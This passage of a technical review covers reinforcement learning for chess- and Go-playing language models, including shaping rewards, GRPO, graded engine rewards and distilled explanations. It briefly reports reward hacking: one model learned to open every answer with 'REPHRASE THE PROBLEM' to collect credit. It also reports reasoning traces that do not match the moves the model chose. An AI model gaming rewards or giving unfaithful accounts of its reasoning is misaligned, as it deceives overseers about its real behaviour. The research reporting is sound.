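| Sharp, then bad | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Safe, then good | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Safe, then bad | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A model trained to maximise the sum of action values will take the safe step and lose a third of the available reward. The advantages, however, add up to the true reward on every path, even though the policy used to compute them is terrible.

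Rewarding each step with its advantage is again potential-based shaping. The advantage of a step under a policy $\mu$ is the expected reward for the step plus $V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$, so the potential is $V^\mu$. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$, the advantages under $\mu$ of the steps $\pi$ takes add up on average to $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximising the sum of advantages maximises the true reward. Action values don't subtract $V^\mu(s)$, so they reward the same expected success again at every step. Ten idle steps that leave the chance of success at 80% earn 8 in action values and 0 in advantages. In chess, the choice between the two doesn't matter when each answer contains a single move, because win rate and advantage then differ only by a constant.

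The guarantee weakens when the advantages are only estimates. Jia and colleagues bound the loss by $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ plus whatever the training fails to optimise. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the estimates, and $C$ measures how much more often some policy could visit a step than that step appears in the data used to measure the error. With five steps, a $C$ of 100 and a typical error of one percentage point, the bound is 1. That is the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. For free text, where almost every trace is new, $C$ would usually be far larger.

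### Progress measured under another policy

If the advantages add up to the final reward minus a constant, it isn't obvious why anyone would bother with them. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use them differently. Their update for a model $\pi$ credits each step with

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is a second policy, which they call the prover, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The first term covers everything that happens up to the final answer. The second covers only the progress made in this one step, meaning the change in the prover's chance of finishing correctly. Since the update doesn't add the later advantages, nothing cancels, and a useful step can earn credit even in a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

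The model can't be its own prover, because ordinary policy-gradient training already uses $A^\pi$ in effect, and adding it again changes only the size of the update. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after good and bad steps alike, while a very weak one fails after both, so the advantages are close to zero in either case. One way to get a prover of moderate strength is to let the model try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is correct, which raises a success chance of $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a good step leaves the model with a 10% chance of success and a bad step with 2%, a gap of 8 points. With four attempts the gap is 27 points, with 32 it is 49, and with 128 it falls back to 8. If the two chances are 60% and 40%, four attempts already shrink the gap from 20 points to 10.

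Setlur and colleagues also offer a theorem. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and $\alpha = 1$, it claims that one update improves the model by at least a positive constant times

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right)\right].$$

The first term is large when the prover's advantages differ a lot between steps, and the second is negative when prover and model disagree about which steps are good. (The last lines of the proof print a minus sign before the second term, but the explanation in the main text requires a plus.)

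The two-step example contradicts this. Suppose the model picks the sharp and the safe step equally often and always follows up well, and let the prover be the policy with the bad follow-ups. The variance term is 0.0625 and the agreement term is −0.0417, so the theorem promises an improvement. But the update credits the sharp step with 1 and the safe one with 2/3 + 1/2, and so makes the safe step more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model's average reward falls from 0.8333 to 0.8319. The mistake seems to be in the proof, which at one point swaps the old policy and the new one in a subtraction. Working out the update directly gives, for small $\eta$ and states weighted by how often the model visits them,

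$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\pi(s,a)\right) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right)\right].$$

The variance is now that of the model's own advantages, which outcome-only training would use anyway, so the prover helps only to the extent that it agrees with the model. Much of the practical advice still holds. A prover whose advantages are all near zero still adds nothing, and one built from several attempts by the same model always ranks the next steps as the model does, so its contribution can't be negative. But a prover with very uneven advantages can no longer make up for disagreeing with the model.

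The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with $\alpha$ set to 5 and 3 respectively, and used a learned network to estimate the prover's advantages. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models. When they rewarded the prover's action values instead of its advantages, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never stopped doing so. That step makes no progress, but it has a high action value under a prover that can solve the problem.

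These gains are consistent with the other main result of Jia and colleagues, who prove that if a fixed dataset covers the relevant steps well enough, learning from total rewards increases the data needed, compared with learning from step rewards, by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. Setlur and colleagues likewise credit their gains to better exploration, which matters because their models generate new traces throughout training and have to find good steps before they can learn from them.

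In the rook-and-bishop ending, Stockfish with plenty of search is too strong a prover, because it holds the draw after either move and so neither move loses any value. Stockfish limited to ten nodes per move is far weaker and would probably lose more often after the difficult move, as would Maia. A reward based on their play would favour capturing the bishop. Setlur and colleagues tested only mathematics problems, so their results don't show whether a weaker engine would train a better chess player.

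## Rewarding the final answer with graded scores

The simplest way to train a model with engine scores is to reward the move it ends up choosing and ignore the reasoning before it. One step of GRPO training then goes like this:

1. A program picks a batch of positions and writes a prompt for each, usually with the position in FEN and a list of the legal moves.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
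3. The program extracts the chosen move from each answer and checks that it is legal.
4. It looks up the engine's score for the move and uses that as the reward, sometimes with a small bonus for following the requested format.
5. It converts each group's rewards into advantages, using the group's average and standard deviation.
6. The training algorithm updates the model with these advantages. It limits how much one step can change the probabilities, and usually also penalises drift away from the starting model.

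Hwang and colleagues trained for 150 steps, using 128 positions per step and eight answers per position. The run covered 19,200 positions once each, produced 153,600 answers and took about 14 hours on four A100 GPUs.

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the move or to the reasoning. In one reported example, a trained model finds a checkmate after writing that the black king is in "the center square", although the king is in the corner. An answer like this earns the full reward for its move, so GRPO would make the false statement more likely too.

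### The arithmetic for four answers

Suppose the model answers one prompt four times, and the moves it picks have win rates of 0.20, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55. None of them is the best move, so a best-move reward gives all four answers 0 and the group teaches nothing. If the win rates themselves are the rewards, the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(-0.20)^2 + 0^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2}{4}} \approx 0.127,$$

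so the advantages are about −1.57, 0, 0.39 and 1.18. Training now pushes the model away from the worst move and towards the best of the four.

But the calculation only covers moves the model tried. If an untried move has a win rate of 0.90, the 0.55 move is a serious mistake, and this step has made the model more likely to play it.

Now suppose the position is almost won and the four moves have win rates of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.007, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. One-point differences from the average, which a slightly longer search could reverse, now move the model about as strongly as the 35-point range did in the first group.

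There are several remedies. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, doesn't divide by the group's spread, so the advantages in the second group are only −0.01 and 0.01, compared with −0.20 to 0.15 in the first. (It also corrects a bias in GRPO that penalises each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one.) Reinforce++ divides by the spread of the whole batch. Another option is to set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.05, the first group keeps its advantages and the second group's shrink to −0.20 and 0.20. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples others in their place. With graded rewards, the equivalent would be to discard any group whose spread is smaller than the engine's error. With all of these remedies, the model learns less about finishing off a won game.

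### The plateau in chess

Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They trained one version of each model using GRPO with a binary best-move reward, and another using GRPO with a graded reward from the large ChessBench surrogate. A third version learned the best moves through supervised fine-tuning, without any reasoning. They tested the models on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the solution.

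The graded reward generally did better than both the binary reward and supervised fine-tuning. The binary reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama. But every model levelled off at or below 25–30% of puzzles solved, while human experts solve 60–80%, according to Hwang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues later adopted a graded move reward of this kind, citing this result.

Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest why the binary reward did so badly. To build a fine-tuning dataset, they had untrained Qwen2.5 models answer 100,000 training positions eight times each and kept the correct answers. The 3-billion-parameter model found the solution move in 5.7% of attempts and the 7-billion-parameter model in 8.9%. At those rates, at most 38% of groups of eight contain a correct answer for the smaller model, and at most 53% for the larger one. (These were instruction-tuned models with a slightly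 different prompt, so the figures for Hwang's models will differ somewhat.)

The remaining groups may also do some harm. Hwang and colleagues add 0.1 to the reward for correct formatting and 0.1 for writing in English. If four answers all pick wrong moves and one of them also breaks the format, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. This trains the model strongly on formatting and not at all on chess. Their training also includes a small bonus for randomness in the model's output, and little counteracts it when every answer gets the same move reward. That could be why their sample traces from Llama and Qwen2.5-3B after binary training are strings of mostly unrelated English words, although nobody has tested this.

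They then tried teaching the models to reason before training them with GRPO. They had OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning model, work through 1,000 chess problems, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama on its reasoning summaries and answers for ten passes. Both models' reasoning traces became much more thorough, but after GRPO Qwen plateaued at a similar level to before, and Llama ended up worse than without the summaries.

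Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models lacked knowledge of chess, and that reinforcement learning can't supply knowledge missing from pretraining. They tested the models in two ways before GRPO. In one test, the model reads a position and one to five moves, then writes out the resulting position. All six models, base and instruction-tuned, scored 0%. In the other, the model picks the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned models scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%. An experiment with the prompt also seems to support the conclusion, since the models learned nothing useful without a list of legal moves.

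### How good is the evidence for missing knowledge?

The 0% score on the board-tracking test is limited evidence. The answer has to be a complete FEN string, so a model that tracks every piece but miscounts one row of empty squares gets no credit. Because every model scored zero, the test also can't show whether models that know more chess reach a higher plateau. The test was run before GRPO, so it doesn't measure what the models still lacked when they stopped improving.

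The explanation does not easily account for one result from the same paper. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B did consistently better under GRPO than the base version. If both versions have the same underlying knowledge, as Hwang and colleagues assume, something other than chess knowledge must have caused the difference.

Hwang and colleagues' prompts list the legal moves in standard algebraic notation, which marks checks with a plus sign and checkmates with a hash sign. For the rook ending, the list would include "Re8#", and a model could choose it without knowing where the pieces stand. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by switching to UCI, a notation that gives only the starting and destination squares (e1e8). Hwang and colleagues had also tried UCI and found that the models learned much less. They suggest that this is because UCI is rarer in pretraining data, but the missing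 check and checkmate marks could also explain it. If the marks do help, some of the 25–30% does not reflect chess skill.

A better test of the explanation is to give a model expert knowledge first and then see whether reinforcement learning improves the model further. Four projects have done roughly this. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a Go model called LoGos. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained chess models, and *Xiangqi-R1* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one for Chinese chess. Their percentages can't be ranked against each other, for the reasons shown in the last column of the table.

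| Study | Training before reinforcement learning | Score before and after it | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | None, or about 1,000 o3 summaries | Plateau at 25–30% | Every move of a puzzle's solution |
| Liu and colleagues | About 12,000 chess texts and 22,000 analyses by other models | 23.4% → 40.2% | Any of Stockfish's top three moves |
| Tang and colleagues | About 40,000 explanations based on Stockfish's analysis | 40.9% → 48.1% | The first move of a puzzle's solution |
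| Ma and colleagues | 10 million positions scored by KataGo, 100,000 commentaries, general reasoning text | 60–70% → about 88% | Any of KataGo's candidate moves |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.1 million moves, then 52,900 positions with comments | 11.9% → 18.1% | The engine's best move |

### Go: the closest to a controlled test

One of the two LoGos models starts from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that got stuck in chess. Ma and colleagues used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions from games by strong amateurs and professionals, and turned the output into text with a fixed template. The text gives the player to move, several candidate moves with their likely continuations, and the best move with its win rate. They trained the model on this text, the commentaries, and long reasoning traces from mathematics and programming, and then trained it further with GRPO.

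The reward is tiered by how KataGo ranks the model's move. KataGo's first choice earns up to 1, its second and third choices up to 0.8, and its fourth to tenth up to 0.6. Any other move in the right format earns 0.1, and a malformed answer earns 0. The model also has to predict the win rate after its move, and a bad prediction lowers the reward by up to 0.1. Within the lower tiers, the reward can drop by up to another 0.2, depending on how far the move's win rate falls below that of the best move.

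The 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.1% and a 32-billion-parameter version 88.6%. When Ma and colleagues applied GRPO directly to models without the Go training, including the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, none reached 67.4%, the score of a KataGo network built to imitate beginners. Another model, whose initial training gave only the next move without the template's analysis, stayed below 50% even after GRPO. So training on millions of good moves wasn't enough without text that connected the moves to the reasons for them.

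A high score on this test is fairly easy to reach, because KataGo lists up to ten candidates per position and even a network that imitates beginners picks one of them two times in three. The network that imitates top amateurs and professionals scores 87.8%, which is too close to LoGos's 88% to distinguish on a test of 1,000 positions. LoGos's explanations are less reliable than its moves. Strong amateur players reviewed 226 answers and judged the move correct in 218. Among those 218, they judged the explanation correct in 121, ambiguous in 60 and wrong in 37.

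Ma and colleagues also found evidence that tracking the board is a bottleneck. LoGos originally received only the list of moves played so far, and its accuracy fell as games got longer. When the prompt also included the current board as a grid, accuracy stayed high past 200 moves. Hwang's models received the current position, but they still had to work out how each candidate move and reply would change it.

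### Chess and Chinese chess

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which picked one of Stockfish's top three moves 13.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for choosing legal moves at random. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 23.4%, and GRPO on 56,000 positions raised it to 40.2%. The reward was 0.6 for a top-three move, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.1 for the right format. Without the list of legal moves in the prompt, the final model found a top move only 20.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues chose the test positions partly by how often the finished model solved them, so 40.2% doesn't estimate its rate in ordinary positions.

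They report one figure closer to Hwang's measure. On 1,008 puzzles where every move had to be right, the final model solved 10.5%, well below 25–30%. This doesn't necessarily mean it was the weaker player, because Liu's puzzles are spread evenly over ratings from 200 to 3000, the prompts ask for moves in UCI notation, and the training positions came from ordinary games, whereas Hwang and colleagues trained on puzzles. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that some fine-tuning followed by GRPO is enough to get past the plateau.

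Tang and colleagues' model, C1, has 4 billion parameters and at first could solve almost no puzzles. After supervised fine-tuning on explanations built around Stockfish's principal variation, it solved 40.9% of them, and reinforcement learning added 7.2 percentage points. That gain came mostly from easier puzzles. The score rose from 51% to 65% on the 100 beginner puzzles but fell from 26% to 22% on the 100 expert puzzles, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This fits Hwang's view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already sometimes do.

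Chen and colleagues scored Chinese chess moves with Pikafish, an engine that searches much as Stockfish does. The model receives a reward of 1 for a legal move, 2 for a move within 100 points of the best on Pikafish's scale, and 3 for the best move. It receives 1 more for correctly judging who is ahead. After the first stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate moves from real games, it chose the best move 19.4% of the time. Training on human commentary then lowered that rate to 11.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 18.1%. Reinforcement learning produced a clearer gain in judging positions, where accuracy in deciding whether Red was ahead, Black was ahead or the position was balanced rose from 43.1% to 62.9%.

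In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning with GRPO after fine-tuning didn't improve move choice. The model matched Stockfish's top move 9–10% of the time at every stage. GRPO did raise the share of legal moves from 38% to 52% and cut false claims of checkmate from 28 to zero.

### How much the grading helps

Results on graded rewards differ across these projects. In Go, the tiered reward did better than rewarding only KataGo's first choice or rewarding its top three equally. The finer adjustments for win rate made no significant difference, though the full reward ended slightly higher. C1, however, improved with a purely binary reward. It was already finding the right move in about two out of five puzzles, which would have left far fewer of its groups with only wrong answers. Partial credit seems to matter most when a model rarely finds the best move.

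Liu and colleagues report the worst result for a graded reward. They scored each move by its rank among the legal moves, and the top-move rate fell from 23.4% to 12.7%. They suspect that learning the order of all the moves distracts the model from finding the best few. This run used only 10,000 positions and had no separate reward for legality, but neither difference easily explains such a large fall. The model chose legal moves 90.3% of the time, and about 14% of those were top moves, almost exactly the random player's rate. A model that had learned to choose higher-ranked moves would at least avoid the bottom half of the ranking. Training seems not to have optimised the reward at all, so the result is weak evidence about whether the reward was a good one.

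Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards under the same GRPO set-up. The expected result, which counts a draw as half a win, gave better puzzle accuracy than either the rank or the probability of winning outright. The rook ending illustrates why the probability of winning did worse. By Stockfish's estimate, h3 would lead to a draw nearly every time, so its chance of winning is close to 0, about the same as for the losing move Re7. A reward based on wins alone is therefore almost a best-move reward in positions like this.

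Poker would need more than a graded score. A poker solver often recommends mixing actions, such as bluffing 30% of the time and folding otherwise. In an equilibrium both actions have the same expected value, so a reward equal to that value gives GRPO no signal for learning the 30% frequency.

### Getting the model to try other moves

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether GRPO gets stuck because the model keeps trying the same few moves. Their method, verbalized action masking (VAM), adds a list of allowed moves to the prompt. If none of the eight answers contains the engine's best move, the program removes the moves the model tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds. In the rook ending, a first round might produce only h3, g3 and Re7. The second prompt would list the other seventeen moves, including Re8. The answers from each round form their own GRPO group,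 and a move outside the list gets a fixed penalty.

They tested VAM on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, training on 100,000 positions. With the same total number of answers, VAM reached higher puzzle accuracy than ordinary GRPO at both sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model with VAM scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter model without it. In full games against a weak setting of Stockfish, models trained with VAM lost fewer centipawns per move.

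VAM adds no chess texts or expert explanations. The model trains on the same positions and engine scores as with ordinary GRPO, but it learns more. So at least part of ordinary GRPO's limitation on these models comes from poor exploration, and missing knowledge can't be the only cause. However, Zhang and colleagues count only the first move of each puzzle, so their results don't show whether VAM would raise performance above Hwang's plateau.

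### Does the plateau belong to the method or the models?

Given the Go results, the most likely cause of the plateau is the combination of GRPO with models that had little or no training in the game. GRPO with graded rewards took Qwen2.5-7B from beginner level to the level of a strong human imitator after the model had been trained on millions of analysed positions. Without that training, the same method stalled in both Go and chess. Hwang and colleagues were therefore probably right that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. Their 1,000 o3 summaries are weak evidence against this, since LoGos was trained on about ten thousand times as many positions.

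Training length is another possible cause. Hwang and colleagues stopped after 150 steps, while Liu and colleagues ran 1,750 and Ma and colleagues around 1,500, with gains continuing for much of the run. Performance that looks flat at step 150 may rise again later, especially if the model has to find good moves by chance before it can learn from them.

The question is still open for chess itself. C1's 48.1% can't be compared directly with 25–30%, because C1 only has to find the first move, while Hwang's models have to find the whole solution. A model that finds each move of a two-move solution with a probability of 52%, independently of the other, solves 27% of the puzzles. Hwang's models could therefore be about as good as C1 on first moves, at least when the prompt marks check and checkmate. To settle the question, someone would have to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on a large amount of engine-based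 analysis, run GRPO for well over a thousand steps with moves in UCI, and compare the result on Hwang's 10,000 puzzles with a GRPO run of the same length without the fine-tuning.

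## Writing training text from engine analysis

Instead of rewarding a model's moves, researchers can write out the engine's analysis as text and train the model to reproduce it. Four forms are common. For the rook ending, with moves in UCI notation, they would look roughly like this:

| Form | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Best move | e1e8 |
| Best line | e1e8 mate |
| Verbalised search | What about rook to e7? Black checks on b1, the rook returns to e1, and Black takes it with mate. No. Rook to e8 is mate, so play e1e8. |
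| Explanation | Black's own pawns on f7, g7 and h7 shut in the king, and nothing can capture or block a rook that checks from e8. Play e1e8. |

The best line is short here because Re8 ends the game. It usually runs for several moves and finishes with the change in the engine's score. A program can write everything in the table except the explanation, which has to come from a language model that may not be able to analyze the position correctly.

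### Comparing the forms in one model

Dionisopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried all four forms on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each form, they fine-tuned the model on a 15-million-token mix that included that form, then ran reinforcement learning on 8,000 examples covering four tasks: finding a good move without a list of legal moves, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing one piece's legal moves.

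They also tried short factual questions about the board, such as whether a king is in check, with computed answers. As a baseline, they used worked answers by Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, and kept only those whose final answer was good enough.

To see how much a model could learn from each kind of text, they trained a much smaller model on 4 million tokens of it for two passes. They then counted the tokens in held-out text that this smaller model predicted with more than 99.5% confidence.

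| Training text | Near-certain tokens | Result for the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Best line | 24% | Among the best |
| Best move | 29% | Among the best |
| Worked answers by Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | Baseline |
| Factual questions | 63% | About the same as the baseline |
| Explanations around an engine line | 10% | Below the baseline |
| Verbalised search | 71% | Below the baseline |

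In verbalised search, a program samples candidate moves, including some poor ones, follows the likely replies, scores the positions with Stockfish, and describes the resulting tree using a large bank of stock phrases. The method had looked promising because the text contains no false statements and shows both where a move leads and how good the outcome is. The stock phrases seem to be the problem. The small model soon memorised them, and the tokens that stayed uncertain were mostly moves and scores. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so most of the training went into phrases like "how about we analyse the line starting with".

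This can't be the only reason, since the explanations had the fewest predictable tokens and also did badly. The comparison also favours short examples. A best-move example has only four tokens to learn, while a verbalised search has several hundred, so the same number of tokens covers roughly a hundred times as many positions in best-move form. The compute per example doesn't fall in proportion, because the model still has to read the whole board each time, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that fine-tuning on best moves is slow. Verbalised search might do better in a comparison with equal numbers of positions.

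Mixing in small amounts of the weaker datasets improved both best-move and best-line training. The strongest model was trained on 60 million tokens of a best-move mix, then 60 million of a best-line mix, and then with reinforcement learning. It beat gpt-oss-120b, a far larger open-weight model from OpenAI, on several of the tests, but did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this is because training mostly on middlegame and endgame positions left the model weak in the opening.

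### When the reasoning and the move disagree

Best-move and best-line training led to similar final scores, but after reinforcement learning, the best-move model often wrote a reasoning trace that had little to do with the move it then played. Its moves were not trivial, and they kept improving even though the traces didn't get longer. The best-line models' traces mostly still matched their moves, and their training was more stable.

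Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that best-line training teaches the model how positions change and what they are worth, while best-move training gives it strong moves but little ability to put the reasons into words. This fits the format of the examples. A best-move prompt contains an instruction to answer immediately, so the model learns to choose a move without writing anything first. When reinforcement learning later requires a trace, the model can earn the full reward by choosing the move as before and filling the trace with text that played no part in the choice. In a best line, each move has to make sense after the ones already written, which is closer to what a useful trace requires.

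Dionisopoulos and colleagues call a trace faithful if it matches the final answer and unfaithful if it doesn't, but this measures only consistency, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. A trace that supports a different move from the one played probably didn't produce that move. A match is weaker evidence that the trace did produce the move, because the model could have selected the move first and then generated a justification for it. A causal test would change the trace and check whether the move changes too, but they didn't run one. They also used only one base model, so best-line training may not have the same effect on others.

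They also found that reinforcement learning reduced false statements in the traces, even though the reward covered only the final answers. Three measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted how well a model would do after it: its test scores, the share of legal moves among those mentioned in its traces, and another model's rating of its reasoning. A team could use these measurements to drop a weak starting model before paying for reinforcement learning, the more expensive stage.

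### Explaining an answer the writer already knows

Dionisopoulos and colleagues produced the explanations in their comparison by giving a language model the starting board, up to five single moves of play and the final board. The explanations still contained made-up claims, including, in one of their examples, that Black ends up a pawn down although the material is level.

Tang and colleagues had more success with a method called master distillation. They give Google's Gemini 3 Flash a puzzle, its solution, its tactical theme and difficulty rating, and Stockfish's principal variation, and prompt it to write four to ten sentences that reach the solution as if it didn't know the answer. The student model, C1, receives only the position and the legal moves.

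After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, C1 solved 20.1% of the test puzzles. It solved 16.3% without the instruction to feign ignorance and 17.3% without the tactical themes. Adding examples made a much larger difference, raising the share solved to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000. C1 thus matched its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solves 40.8% of the same puzzles on its own, even before reinforcement learning. The correct moves in the training text came from Stockfish, which helps explain this result.

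Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful, but they tested only whether its first move was right. The training text doesn't describe how the move was actually found. Stockfish found it by searching a huge number of positions, and Gemini then wrote plausible reasoning that leads to it. That reasoning may be close to what a person would think for a simple fork, but for a hard puzzle, a few sentences may leave out the calculation that shows the move works. Tang and colleagues suspect this too. Fine-tuning on hard puzzles worked worse than fine-tuning on a random selection, and reinforcement learning didn't improve C1's results on expert puzzles.

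### QUEEN: a chess network joined to a language model

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model to a network that already plays chess, rather than teaching the language model chess from text alone. Their model, QUEEN, has about 4 billion parameters and combines SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model, with a network from Leela.

Leela's network computes a set of numbers from the position for each of the 64 squares at every layer. Bhaskar and colleagues added cross-attention layers to the language model, which let it use these numbers as it writes. The new layers contribute nothing at first, so the language model works exactly as it did before, and training gradually increases their effect.

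They trained the connection on questions with computed answers and left both original networks unchanged. The questions come in four stages:

1. Where are the pieces now?
2. Which moves, captures and checks are possible?
3. Where would the pieces be after a given sequence of one to eight moves?
4. Which moves, captures and checks would be possible then?

The model answered between 96% and nearly 100% of held-out questions correctly at every stage. In a similar test by Hwang and colleagues, the untrained models had scored 0%.

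GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model from OpenAI, then wrote the first explanations. It analysed 15,000 positions for about $650, and Bhaskar and colleagues kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and lowered the win rate by no more than 10 points. Each analysis contains prose, a best move, a line of play, a few promising moves and an evaluation. After training on them, the smaller model was rated 1782. Versions without Leela's network or without the question stages were rated only 514, the same as a model that lost every game.

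### Merging explanations

The model then improved over seven rounds. In each round, a program works through roughly 400,000 positions as follows:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If each would cost at least 5 points of win rate according to Stockfish, the program replaces the worst with Stockfish's own choice.
2. The model separately analyses the three positions that result.
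3. If one of these analyses recommends an illegal move or a serious mistake, or its evaluation is far from Stockfish's, the program starts again from that position. It gives up after five attempts.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one for the original position. It has to recommend the move that leaves the opponent worst off according to those analyses, and it may not add any chess content of its own. The program replaces the numerical evaluation with Stockfish's.
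5. The program finds the first point where the new line differs from the model's original line, and discards the new analysis if Stockfish rates its move there as worse.

The model then trains on the remaining analyses, between 150,000 and 283,000 per round. This method applies an engine's search rule to text, passing explanations back along with the scores. In each round, the program looks one move further ahead than the model does by itself, then trains the model to write the result directly. The restarts in step 3 lead the program to positions the model gets wrong but whose successors it handles well, which are the ones where the model can learn from merging.

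Stockfish supplies good moves the model missed, selects the mistakes to work on, sets the evaluations, and filters the merged analyses. It writes none of the prose, but because of these roles QUEEN was not self-taught in the way AlphaZero was.

QUEEN's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each model played only 32 games, so the standard error is roughly 80 points. Chance could easily explain the drop in the fifth round, but not the total gain of 915 points.

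### How good are QUEEN's explanations?

Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both set to high reasoning effort. They tested the models' moves on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions, and counted any move that lost at least 10 points of win rate as a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol, also at high effort, scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
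|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| Puzzles: first move is not a mistake | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Puzzles: no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary positions: first move is not a mistake | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary positions: no mistake in the whole line | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Soundness of the lines discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Use of chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
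| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

QUEEN is the strongest player of the three, with a rating close to the median grandmaster's in fast games on Lichess (2730). Its lead over Gemini shrinks from 9 points to 2 when the whole line of a puzzle has to be sound, and a 2-point gap could be chance. QUEEN's training also excluded moves that lost 10 points or more by Stockfish's estimate. This may have helped it, because the test used the same standard.

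The explanation scores need more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own answers along with the others, and QUEEN had learned its style of explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge had Stockfish's top three variations and an automatic blunder check to help it assess the lines, but no comparable help with concepts, such as whether a knight forks two pieces. No human players rated the explanations.

Even so, the low score for concepts is believable, because nothing in the training loop checks them. Stockfish can detect a bad move but not a false statement about a good one. A sample QUEEN explanation in the paper describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. If an error like this appears in one of the three analyses, the merging model may copy it and has instructions not to correct it, so QUEEN can learn it again. GPT-5.6 Luna, another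 OpenAI model, plays 875 points worse than QUEEN but scored slightly higher on concepts, at 2.94.

QUEEN might also be copying Leela's preferred move and then inventing a justification. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This suggests that QUEEN isn't simply copying Leela, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning determines the move, because small random differences could also change the choice among nearly equal moves.

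In another version, a program wrote the first explanations instead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It verbalised a search tree using templates based on Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation, and added plausible human mistakes from a weak version of Maia. With these explanations, the model started at 2115 instead of 1782 and was still ahead after three rounds of merging, at 2497 compared with 2346. So verbalised search can work well as training text. This model already had Leela's knowledge of the position and mainly needed to learn how to present an analysis, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to learn both chess and the phrasing from the same tokens.

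### What text adds, and what it restricts

Text can show a model a move it would never have found, whereas a reward gives it information only about moves it has tried. Naming the best of thirty equally likely moves conveys about 4.9 bits, while learning whether a guess was right conveys about 0.3 bits on average if the guess has a 5.7% chance of success, the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for an untrained 3-billion-parameter model. Text can also show what happens after the move and why a tempting alternative fails, which a model can't learn from the reward alone.

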